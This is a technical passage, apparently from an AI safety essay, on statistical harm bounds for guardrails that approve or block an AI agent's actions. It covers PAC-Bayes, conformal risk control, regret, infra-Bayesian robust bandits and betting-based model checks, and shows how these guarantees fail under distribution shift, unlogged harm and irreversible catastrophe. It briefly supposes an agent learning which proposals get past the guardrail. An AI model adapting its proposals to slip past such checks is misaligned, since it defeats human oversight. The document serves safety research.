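Suppose n is 10,000, the KL term is 5 nats and δ is 5%. The right-hand side is then about (5 + 8.3)/10,000, or 0.00133. By Pinsker's inequality, the true harm rate is at most about 2.6 percentage points above the observed one. Solving the binary divergence for R directly gives a sharper limit, especially when harm is rare:

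| Harmful approvals in 10,000 cases | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.36% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 11.6% |

The proof is short if ρ picks a single rule. Let k be the binary divergence between that rule's observed and true harm rates. For any fixed rule, the expected value of e^(n·k) is at most 2√n, whatever distribution the cases come from, as long as they are independent. The prior-weighted average of e^(n·k) over all rules therefore also has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. If it doesn't, then a rule with prior weight w satisfies

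w · e^(n·k) ≤ 2√n/δ,

because one term in a sum of positive terms can't exceed the sum. Taking logarithms gives the theorem. If ρ is spread over many rules, a formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan puts the KL term in place of ln(1/w).

This argument doesn't require a rule to describe the world. The prior weight also matters much less than it does for the Bayesian harm bound, because only its logarithm enters the calculation. For a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, that logarithm has a magnitude of about 69 nats, so if the rule approved no harmful action in 10,000 cases, its true harm rate is at most about 0.8%. For a theory of the same length, the Bayesian bound required a threshold α below 4 × 10^−32.

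In the example of the two safeguards, both fail together in 0.5% of trials, but every theory in the class treats the failures as independent. After 10,000 trials, the plausible set's highest estimate was at most 0.018%. If the designer instead counts the joint failures and finds 50, the bound is about 0.84%, which is above the true rate. The KL term in this bound is zero because there is no rule to choose.

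With a very large class, the KL term can make the bound useless. Alquier's example is a small neural network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1. If all such networks have equal prior probability and one of them classifies 10,000 images perfectly, a simple PAC-Bayes bound on its error rate is still far above 100%. A better prior can fix this. *Information on trajectories*, a 2026 paper on martingale methods, reports this effect for a deep network, changing only the prior and keeping the data and classifier fixed. The bound is useless with an uninformed prior and tight with one centred on the pretrained weights. Such a prior is legitimate if the pretraining didn't use the cases that appear in the bound.

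### What a low harm rate leaves open

A PAC-Bayes bound covers only observed harm. If nine out of ten joint failures go unlogged, a limit of 0.13% on logged harm is compatible with a real harm rate of 1.3%. Outcomes are also hard to observe, because when an earlier guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful.

Future cases must also resemble the sample. If 1% of them occur during a software update that switches off both safeguards, and the sample contains no such cases, the harm rate can rise from 0.13% to about 1.13%. Alquier writes that there is "still a lot of work to do" on changes in the distribution. Such changes are likely for a guardrail, because an agent that learns which proposals get through will probably make different proposals.

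Even if neither problem arises, the bound applies only to the average over cases. A harm rate of 0.13% could mean that every approved action carries a small risk, or that one case in 800 has an action that is certain to cause harm. The guardrail in the original proposal is supposed to identify and reject the dangerous actions, but a PAC-Bayes bound can only certify how often the guardrail fails to do this.

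For catastrophes, the required sample is also very large. With the same KL term and confidence level, certifying a harm rate below one in a million takes about 17 million independent cases with no harmful approvals.

### Conformal risk control

A related method adjusts one setting of an existing guardrail until its harm rate on past cases is low enough. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives the basic theorem. Suppose the guardrail estimates harm, perhaps with a Bayesian posterior over false theories, and rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a limit C. Lowering C can only remove approvals, so it can't increase the number of harmful actions approved.

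The designer picks a target harm rate and collects n calibration cases. For each possible limit, the procedure counts the harmful approvals in those cases, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It then chooses the loosest limit for which the result does not exceed the target. With 9,999 cases and a target of 0.1%, the guardrail may approve at most nine harmful actions in the calibration cases. The theorem guarantees that the probability of a harmful approval in the next case is at most 0.1%.

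The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases, including the next one, would not change their joint probability. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the 10,000. Since the procedure assumes the worst result for that case, its limit is at least as strict as one set for the same target using the results of all 10,000.

The guarantee is weaker than a PAC-Bayes bound in one respect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the next case. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a guardrail whose harm rate is well above the target, because the theorem only bounds the average harm rate across calibration sets. However, the method needs no prior and no KL term.

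The method does need its most conservative setting to meet the target in every case, a condition stated in *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to the design of automatic controllers. The procedure falls back on that setting when no looser one qualifies. For a guardrail, this would usually mean rejecting everything, which is safe for a chatbot but perhaps not for a system steering a vehicle.

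Stricter settings must also never cause more harm. This condition fails if an agent responds to a rejected action by finding a worse one that the guardrail approves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition makes the procedure stable, and that stability is enough to prove a guarantee. Some procedures that don't meet the condition may therefore still have a guarantee, but someone has to prove separately that they are stable.

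### When one action affects the next

The bounds so far assume independent or exchangeable cases, but an agent's actions affect what it sees later. Several versions of PAC-Bayes relax this assumption, but they have drawbacks.

*Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) uses data gathered by an earlier system to estimate how well a different policy would have done. The method divides each outcome by the probability with which the earlier system chose the action that led to it, so if the system chose an action 1% of the time, each resulting outcome counts 100 times. Given the past, the errors of this estimate average to zero, so they form a martingale and the usual proof applies. But an action that the earlier system never took has no outcomes to reweight, so a guardrail's own records can't be used this way to evaluate the actions it always blocked.

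Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove bounds for data with almost any kind of dependence. They use Ville's inequality, as Bengio and colleagues did for the harm bound, so their bounds hold at all times at once and a designer can check them after every case. Their supermartingale doesn't depend on a true theory, because it compares each loss with its conditional expectation given the past, and the expected difference is zero under any process.

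These bounds, though, limit the average conditional risk over past rounds. Suppose an agent has taken 10,000 actions with little recorded harm. The bound then implies that those actions were, on average, not very risky when taken, so the good record was not just luck. The next action may still be certain to cause harm without violating the bound.

Any conclusion about the future requires an assumption that connects it to the past. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025) studies processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its bound contains the pseudo-spectral gap, which measures how fast the influence of the starting state fades. Halving the gap doubles the part of the bound that contains the KL term. Earlier work on dependent data assumed values for constants of this kind, which makes the bound wrong if the assumption is wrong.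 Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate the gap from the data, which is possible without strong further assumptions if the number of states is finite. The estimate is less reliable when some states are very rare.

The process must also be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In a stationary process with finitely many states, every state that occurs keeps recurring. An irreversible catastrophe doesn't fit, because the states before it never return.

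### A seven-nat limit on prediction error

The earlier limit on a Bayesian mixture's log loss is a regret bound, and its proof needs no assumption about the data whatsoever. Let m(x) be the probability that a Bayesian mixture gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and let τ(x) be the probability under one theory τ with prior weight w. The mixture is a weighted sum over all theories, so it is at least as large as any one term:

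m(x) ≥ w · τ(x), and therefore −ln m(x) ≤ −ln τ(x) + ln(1/w).

The ln(1/w) limit on extra loss holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. For each of the 1,024 equally weighted theories in the bandit experiment, the limit is about 6.9 nats, or about 0.000007 nats per observation over a million observations.

Demski and Garrabrant interpret the theories as experts and their posterior weights as the system's trust in them. Each time an expert predicts better than the mixture, the system trusts it more. The system's total log loss can't exceed an expert's by more than ln(1/w), where w is the expert's prior weight, because by that point the system would be copying the expert completely.

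The regret bound is small partly because log loss suits Bayes' rule well. For other losses, the regret usually grows with time. Alquier describes a standard method that weights theories by their past losses, much like a loss-based posterior. If the loss is convex and between 0 and 1, such as the distance between a forecast and the outcome, the method's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best of M theories by at most √(T · ln M / 2). For 1,024 theories and a million rounds, this is about 1,860 in total, or 0.0019 per round.

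All of these limits are relative to the theories in the class. In the safeguard example, the mixture can satisfy its regret bound while assigning joint failure a fiftieth of its true probability. Even when the class contains a very good theory, predicting well does not guarantee acting safely.

### Why good predictions can lead to unsafe actions

A system's loss depends only on its forecasts about things that happened. Suppose a guardrail has approved a million routine actions, and two theories make the same forecasts about all of them. The first theory gives a 99% chance that an unusual, untried action would cause harm, and the second gives 1%. The two theories and any mixture of them have the same log loss, so the regret bound holds whichever theory the system believes about the unusual action. The dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter relies on the same gap in the data.

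AIXI, the idealized agent with a universal prior, has a regret bound for its predictions that holds even in an uncomputable world. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether it also acts well there, and answer, "We don't know." The two results they discuss about its actions both assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the class. The first is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its own prior, which is almost true by definition. The second is that a version of AIXI that explores by Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in environments that a program with access to random bits can simulate.

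Realizability isn't sufficient either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts how the dogmatic prior refuted a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

Demski and Garrabrant also list things that can go wrong without realizability even when prediction loss stays bounded. Probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may be wrong. The last two matter directly for a guardrail, because harm that the records miss is a hidden quantity and whether an action would cause harm is a causal question.

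Even for actions the system does take, a regret bound limits only the total loss, and the system can lose the whole amount at once. Suppose a theory with prior weight 1/1024 predicts that an action will certainly cause harm, and all the others predict that it won't. If all the theories have predicted equally well so far, the mixture puts the probability of harm at 1/1024, or about 0.1%. A guardrail that uses this average and has a limit of 1% approves the action. If harm follows, the mixture loses 6.9 nats more than the theory that was right, which is the full amount the bound allows.

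With a 1% limit on the predicted probability of harm, approving an action that the best theory correctly predicts is certain to cause harm adds at least 4.6 nats to the mixture's log loss relative to that theory. A bound of 6.9 nats on the total excess loss therefore allows one such mistake but not two, provided the mixture has not predicted better than that theory elsewhere. That would be an excellent record for a weather forecaster, but if the one mistake is a catastrophe, learning from it doesn't help.

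The plausible-set rule would have blocked this action at α = 0.0001, since the theory that predicts harm still has about a thousandth of the weight. But the regret bound doesn't guarantee that a theory stays in the plausible set. A theory drops out by predicting worse than the mixture, and the bound only limits how much worse the mixture can predict than the theory.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

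Regret can also be zero after a catastrophic mistake. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, in each of a million rounds. If it chooses A in the first round, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it chooses B first, it never loses anything. An agent that starts with A loses 999,999, but its regret is zero under the usual definition. That definition holds the losses for each action in each round fixed when it compares the agent with an alternative, and after the agent's first choice of A, both actions lose 1 in every round.

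Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, avoid this by defining policy regret, which compares the agent's result with what would have happened if it had followed the alternative from the start. In the example, policy regret is 999,999. If the environment's memory is bounded, learners with low ordinary regret can be converted into learners with low policy regret. But they prove that no learner can keep its average policy regret small against every environment with unlimited memory, and an irreversible catastrophe amounts to unlimited memory.

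In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learners with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is reasonable only if all mistakes are recoverable. They therefore change the objective to the product of the agent's payoffs, where the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. This product is the agent's probability of surviving all the rounds.

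The product is much more demanding than an average. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds with a risk of 1/√T in each. Its average risk goes to zero as T grows, so by the usual standard it learns successfully. But with T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per round, and the probability of surviving every round is about 2 × 10^−44. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that in this setting total regret, not just average regret, must go to zero as T grows. Learning is also harder because the agent observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was.

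Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. They also show that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking for help toward zero. This result requires an assumption about the mentor instead of a true theory of the world, much as the imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda did.

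### Agnostic reinforcement learning

A learner can look directly for a good policy without trying to describe the world. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the learner tries to find a policy that does almost as well as the best one in a given class, without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. Li studies how much data this takes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

For supervised learning, such as sorting labelled examples, the corresponding theory is nearly complete, and the amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, if that number is finite. For reinforcement learning, there are policy classes for which the number of samples must be at least about

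min(Aᴴ, number of policies, number of states × A) / ε².

Here A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far the result may fall short of the best policy. Suppose each episode has 20 choices between two actions, and the class has one policy for each of the roughly one million possible sequences. If the number of states is also large and ε is 0.1, the learner may need on the order of 100 million samples, whereas a supervised learner with a million classifiers would need on the order of 1,400.

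The difference arises because a labelled example tests every classifier, while an episode tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. Once we have the label, we can check what each classifier would have answered. But if only one sequence of 20 choices leads to a good result, almost every episode rules out one sequence and leaves the rest untested.

This lower bound holds even with a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. Learning can be much harder without one. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, define the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is roughly how many different combinations of states and actions its policies can reach. If it is bounded, a learner with a simulator can find a good policy efficiently. But for some of these classes, a learner that has to act in the environment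 itself needs more than any polynomial number of episodes. Jia and colleagues also identify a structural condition on the class that, together with bounded spanning capacity, makes efficient learning possible without a simulator.

An expert can help, but then realizability matters again. Li considers a learner that can ask an expert how valuable any action would be. If the expert's policy is in the class, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. If it isn't, the data needed may grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity, which can be very large.

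Even the favourable results in this field are of limited use against catastrophes, because they measure learning in episodes and assume that the environment resets after each one, whatever the learner did. An agent that needs a million episodes to find a safe policy may cause harm in most of them.

Kosoy and Pathak similarly describe agnostic guarantees as difficult to obtain beyond supervised learning and usually out of reach in reinforcement learning, even with unlimited computing power. In the simpler bandit setting, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so with a million policies the guarantee is empty for about the first million rounds. Their alternative, robust bandits, still requires a true hypothesis but allows it to leave part of the world unspecified.

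## Can theories that describe only part of the world restore a guarantee?

Theories that describe only part of the world can partly restore a guarantee. Only one of a learner's theories has to be true for the learner to be able to do about as well as that theory allows. But the existing theorems limit lost reward, not the probability that a particular action causes harm.

A partial hypothesis constrains some probabilities and leaves the rest open. In the example of the two safeguards, one partial hypothesis is only that the first safeguard has at most a 1% chance of failing in each trial, whatever happened before. Many probability distributions fit this description, including some in which the safeguards fail independently and some in which the second fails whenever the first does. Together these distributions form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions. Convex means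 the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains its limiting cases, so there is always a worst one.

The hypothesis is true if the real distribution lies anywhere in the set. It does here because the first safeguard fails 1% of the time, even though every complete theory in the original class was false. In the worst case, the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, so the probability of joint failure is 1%, safely above the true 0.5%. This is the Fréchet limit again, but seeing one safeguard fail alone doesn't rule out the partial hypothesis, as it would a complete theory in which the safeguards always fail together.

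Theories that describe only part of the world also avoid part of the grain-of-truth problem. Suppose an environment runs a copy of the system and contradicts its forecast of every odd-numbered bit, but always makes the even-numbered bits 0. The system can't give the full theory of this environment any weight, but the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 is short, easy to compute and true.

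Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory of learning and decision-making called infra-Bayesianism, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) contrasts it with an older approach, which adds a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. That approach typically needs a model that is roughly right everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A partial hypothesis can leave the environment's behavior outside those regions unspecified.

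### Deciding by the worst case

A learner can't average over a credal set, because the set doesn't assign probabilities to its members. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn the same as a bet on black, but less than either bet on the first urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets on the second urn would then add up to $100, so equal values would be $50 each, the same as for the first urn. A credal set that allows any probability of red from 40% to 60% explains it, because each bet on the second urn is then worth $40 in the worst case, compared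 with $50 for the first.

For a learner, the value of an action x under a hypothesis h is

v(x) = the lowest expected reward of x under any distribution that h allows for x.

The value V of the hypothesis is the highest v(x) over all actions. If V* is the value of the true hypothesis, the learner's regret after T rounds is

regret = T · V* − expected total reward.

Regret therefore compares the learner with someone who knows the true partial hypothesis but nothing about what it leaves open. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the true hypothesis allows any success rate from 90% to 100% for action A and from 70% to 100% for action B. That person would choose A for its higher minimum, so V* is 0.9. If B always succeeds, a learner that earns 0.9 per round has no regret, although it could have earned 1.

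Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if A succeeds at least 90% of the time, it also succeeds at least half the time. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the reward of the worst possible outcome.

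### Robust bandits

Kosoy turned this into a repeated game that later papers call robust bandits. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a known class, without revealing it. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and may use everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the corresponding reward.

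The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open, which need not be hostile. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting times. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. How residents divide those trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the traffic on a crossing road and the total number of leisure trips, but not how they are divided.

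For hypothesis classes with a suitable linear structure, including the one in this example, Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The bound grows with the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. It becomes weak when a hypothesis only just touches the edge of the possible outcomes, because a tiny error in estimating such a hypothesis can greatly change which outcomes it allows.

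The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations about average outcomes, such as "the failure rate is 1%", rather than inequalities, such as "the failure rate is at most 1%". Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, and proves a lower bound on regret for a family of problems that approaches inequalities as a limit. In 20 dimensions, regret in that limit grows at least as fast as T^0.89. This is a problem for safety, because a cap on the failure rate is often the most a designer can defend. For example, a failure rate that drifts between 0.5% and 1% satisfies the cap but not the equation.

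Kosoy's theorem did not address computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Its regret is also about √T, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. (Their own proof gave T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.)

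Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner would also give fast algorithms for many problems believed to have none. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. The four outcomes in the safeguard example would cause no trouble, but a long list could. With these changes, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard. When there are only a few actions, however, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits already achieves √T regret in polynomial time. Partial hypotheses are therefore most useful when there are too many actions to try them all.

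Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes, where actions affect later states within an episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, their regret bound is about H · √(S³AT). For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this is about 707 · √T, so even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 500,000 episodes. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Still, the worst-case standard makes some otherwise unlearnable problems learnable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

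### Why low regret can still mean harm

These learners are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assume the worst about whatever it leaves open. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest value, and repeats the action that is best under that hypothesis until the results narrow the set. In a simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, the learner starts with a very small set of outcomes it considers possible and enlarges the set when results fall outside it. If the set contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action to learn more.

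That is sensible when mistakes do little harm. The plausible-set guardrail does the opposite, blocking an action if it looks dangerous under any plausible theory. If each harmful outcome reduces reward by one unit, a regret of √T over T = 1 million rounds still allows about 1,000 harmful outcomes beyond those that are unavoidable under the true hypothesis. Regret also adds up all rewards, so large gains elsewhere can offset a harm in the total.

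Like ordinary regret, this kind of regret can be zero after an irreversible catastrophe, though for a different reason. Under Appel and Kosoy's definition, a hypothesis is true only if the real distribution stays within the allowed set after every possible history, including those the learner could have avoided. Suppose that after some catastrophe every action earns zero forever. These hypotheses apply the same constraints before and after the catastrophe, so a true one must allow zero reward for every action from the start. If rewards are never negative, V* is then zero, and a learner that causes the catastrophe in the first round has no regret.

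### An infra-Bayesian agent with two choices

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). It can use a prior to average over some uncertainties and take the worst case over others.

If an infra-Bayesian agent applied Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its set, the worst distribution after an observation might differ from the worst one before it, and the agent could abandon a plan that it had been right to make. To prevent this, the infra-Bayesian rule stores with each distribution the probability it gave to what happened and the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and in four test problems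 the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities can change at every step in any way. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it earns 0.3 less per step than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could earn 0.5 less. But Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

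A second experiment includes a trap. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000, while a safe world has no penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of these two worlds, and the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The table shows results for the Bayesian agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

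| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of these catastrophes without needing a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a median regret about 100 times the Bayesian's, roughly what an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm 99 times. It had no catastrophes in those worlds, so it did worse than the Bayesian on regret but better on safety.

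In the trap experiment, every agent's hypothesis class contained the true world, so the experiment tests a badly chosen prior rather than a missing theory. The problems are also tiny, each with a handful of hypotheses, a finite list of outcomes and no states that carry over between steps. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the results do not yet demonstrate the √T guarantees. They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose correctly for every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the whole set-up in advance and had nothing to learn.

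### A harm bound from partial hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues list the use of partial explanations as an open problem for their harm bound. A theory that explains all the data will usually be too large to compute with, so they suggest basing bounds on something closer to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. Such bounds might also remove the need for a prior that gives weight to one complete and correct model.

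A credal set gives the data a range of probabilities instead of a single likelihood, so Bayes' rule doesn't directly apply. Appel and Kosoy replace the posterior with a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably profits when the market's forecasts stray far from what the hypothesis allows. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so the total of these errors is limited.

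Betting can also produce a simple harm bound. Take the hypothesis that the first safeguard has at most a 1% chance of failing in each trial, and start a bet against it with one dollar. The money doubles whenever the safeguard fails, and is multiplied by 98/99 whenever it works. If the real failure probability is p, the expected factor is

2p + (98/99) · (1 − p),

which equals 1 when p is 1% and is smaller when p is smaller. If the hypothesis is true, the money therefore never rises in expectation, whatever the rest of the world does. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If the system discards the hypothesis only when that happens, a true hypothesis survives forever with probability at least 95%. If the safeguard really fails 2% of the time, the system typically discards the hypothesis after about 770 trials.

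The system can run a separate bet of this kind against each of its partial hypotheses, and set the harm bound to the highest worst-case probability of harm under any hypothesis that survives its bet. If at least one hypothesis is true, including in what it implies about harm, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 95%. The real probabilities only have to stay within the range that one hypothesis allows, whereas the original proof needed them to equal those of one theory. The bound doesn't depend on prior weights, and since the system tests each hypothesis separately instead of ranking them, adding a more accurate hypothesis can't eliminate a pessimistic one.

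Vague hypotheses also survive the data. No data can refute the hypothesis that anything can happen, and under it every action might be certain to cause harm. If the class contains that hypothesis, the guardrail blocks everything forever. A loose cap on the failure probability causes a milder version of this problem. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, the data never rule out a cap of 20%, so the bound stays at 20% however much data arrives. Ranges such as 0.5% to 1.5% and 10% to 20% work better, because a low failure rate refutes the higher range. But the real failure probability then has to stay inside a single range after every history. The designer has to make the hypotheses specific enough to permit useful actions without making all of them false.

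This choice matters most for situations missing from the data. Suppose a hypothesis limits failures only during normal operation, and an agent proposes an action during a software update. The hypothesis allows any probability of harm during an update, so its worst case is certain harm and the guardrail blocks the action. This is much safer than relying on the closest complete theory, which gave a risk of 0.01%. But to permit any action during an update, the designer has to replace the hypothesis with one that also limits failures during updates, and can't use records from normal operation to check whether that limit is true.

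## Can the system notice that none of its theories is right?

The system can't tell from its current posterior alone that none of its theories is right. Bayes' rule divides each theory's score by the sum of all the scores, so the posterior probabilities add up to one however badly all the theories predict. For the same reason, at least one theory always ends up with at least as much weight as it had in the prior.

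*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two theories. If the kitchen takes precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is one in 10 billion under the first theory and about one in 3,000 under the second. With equal prior weights, the careless-kitchen theory now has a posterior probability of 99.99997%, even though it also made the result very unlikely. The inspector starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, but the posterior can't show this because it only compares the two kitchen theories.

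Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, contrast the statistician, who knows that a model is an approximation, with the idealized Bayesian reasoner, which is certain that one of its theories is exactly true. Even when none is, the reasoner gives zero probability to the data that would keep it from finding the truth. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that checking whether all the theories are wrong requires a method outside Bayes' rule.

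A system cannot conclude that all its theories are wrong just because they assign the data a low probability. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of 2^−100 under the theory that the coin is fair, even when that theory is true. A useful check must test a feature of the data that a good theory would predict correctly.

### Checks that need no rival theory

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data that the fitted theories would produce:

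1. Choose a number that summarizes one feature of the data.
2. Draw a theory at random from the posterior, use it to simulate a dataset of the same size, and repeat this many times.
3. Count how often the simulated number is at least as extreme as the real one.

The two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and fail together 0.5% of the time, but every theory treats the failures as independent. In 1,000 trials, each safeguard might fail ten times, with five of those failures coinciding. Only about one simulated dataset in a million has five or more joint failures, so a check that uses this count as its summary rejects the whole class of theories, even if nobody has proposed a shared cause.

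The result depends on the choice of summary. If the summary is the number of times the first safeguard fails, the class passes, because the posterior failure rate has already been fitted to that number. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether these checks have enough power, or chance of finding a real error, but reply that all sides accept their purpose, which is to reject a model without needing a specific alternative. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, they add that passing a check is good evidence that an error is absent only if the model would probably have failed had the error been present.

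Gelman and his colleagues found such an error in their first model of American voters, which assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the model's curves against survey answers, the fit was poor. A more complex model showed that the gap in voting between rich and poor people was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the posterior probability of either model. White and colleagues mention two other warning signs: uncertainty ranges that miss too many observations, and errors that fall mostly in one direction.

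With enough data, almost any model fails some check. Gelman and Shalizi therefore look for errors that would invalidate specific conclusions. For a guardrail, this means checking the features that the harm estimate depends on, such as how often failures coincide.

Repeated checks create another problem for a guardrail. A 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, so a system that checks after every trial will probably raise a false alarm eventually, even if the class contains the truth.

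### Betting against the whole class

Betting against a theory avoids the problem of repeated checks. The system starts with one dollar to bet against a theory τ. Before each observation, it chooses a rival forecast a, and when the observation z arrives, it multiplies its money by a(z)/τ(z). If τ is true, the expected amount of money doesn't rise, because τ cancels just as the true theory did in the proof of the harm bound. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so the system can check the total after every observation. Statisticians call the running total a test martingale and the amount at any moment an e-value.

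To test a whole class, the system can run a bet against every theory and permanently discard each theory whose bet reaches $100. The alarm sounds when no theories are left. If the class contains the true theory, a false alarm requires the bet against that theory to reach $100, so the chance of one is at most 1%, however many theories there are and whatever their prior weights.

The rival forecast can even be the class's own posterior-weighted average. The bet against a theory then reaches $100 when the theory's posterior falls to a hundredth of its prior weight. This can't happen to all the theories at the same moment, but it can happen to each at a different moment, so the posterior's history can sometimes reveal that none of them is right even though its current value can't. For the fair coin and the two theories that put heads at 0.9 and 0.1, the alarm sounds once heads has led by three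 at some point and tails has led by three at another. This happens within roughly 90 tosses in about half of all runs.

This version rarely helps in the safeguard example, because the posterior settles on the closest theory. The bet needs a forecast from outside the class. Suppose the rival forecast allows for a shared cause and gives all four outcomes their true probabilities. It gains an average of about 0.018 nats per trial on the closest independent theory, so after about 260 trials the average log-odds correspond to 100 to 1 against independence. It takes about 60 more trials to beat every independent theory, including the one that fits best in hindsight.

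Each joint failure multiplies the money by 50, while a trial without failures adds only half a percent. More than a quarter of runs of 260 trials contain no joint failure. The alarm usually goes off only at the second one, which comes after 400 trials on average. If all the failure rates were ten times lower, the figure of 260 trials would rise to about 1,600.

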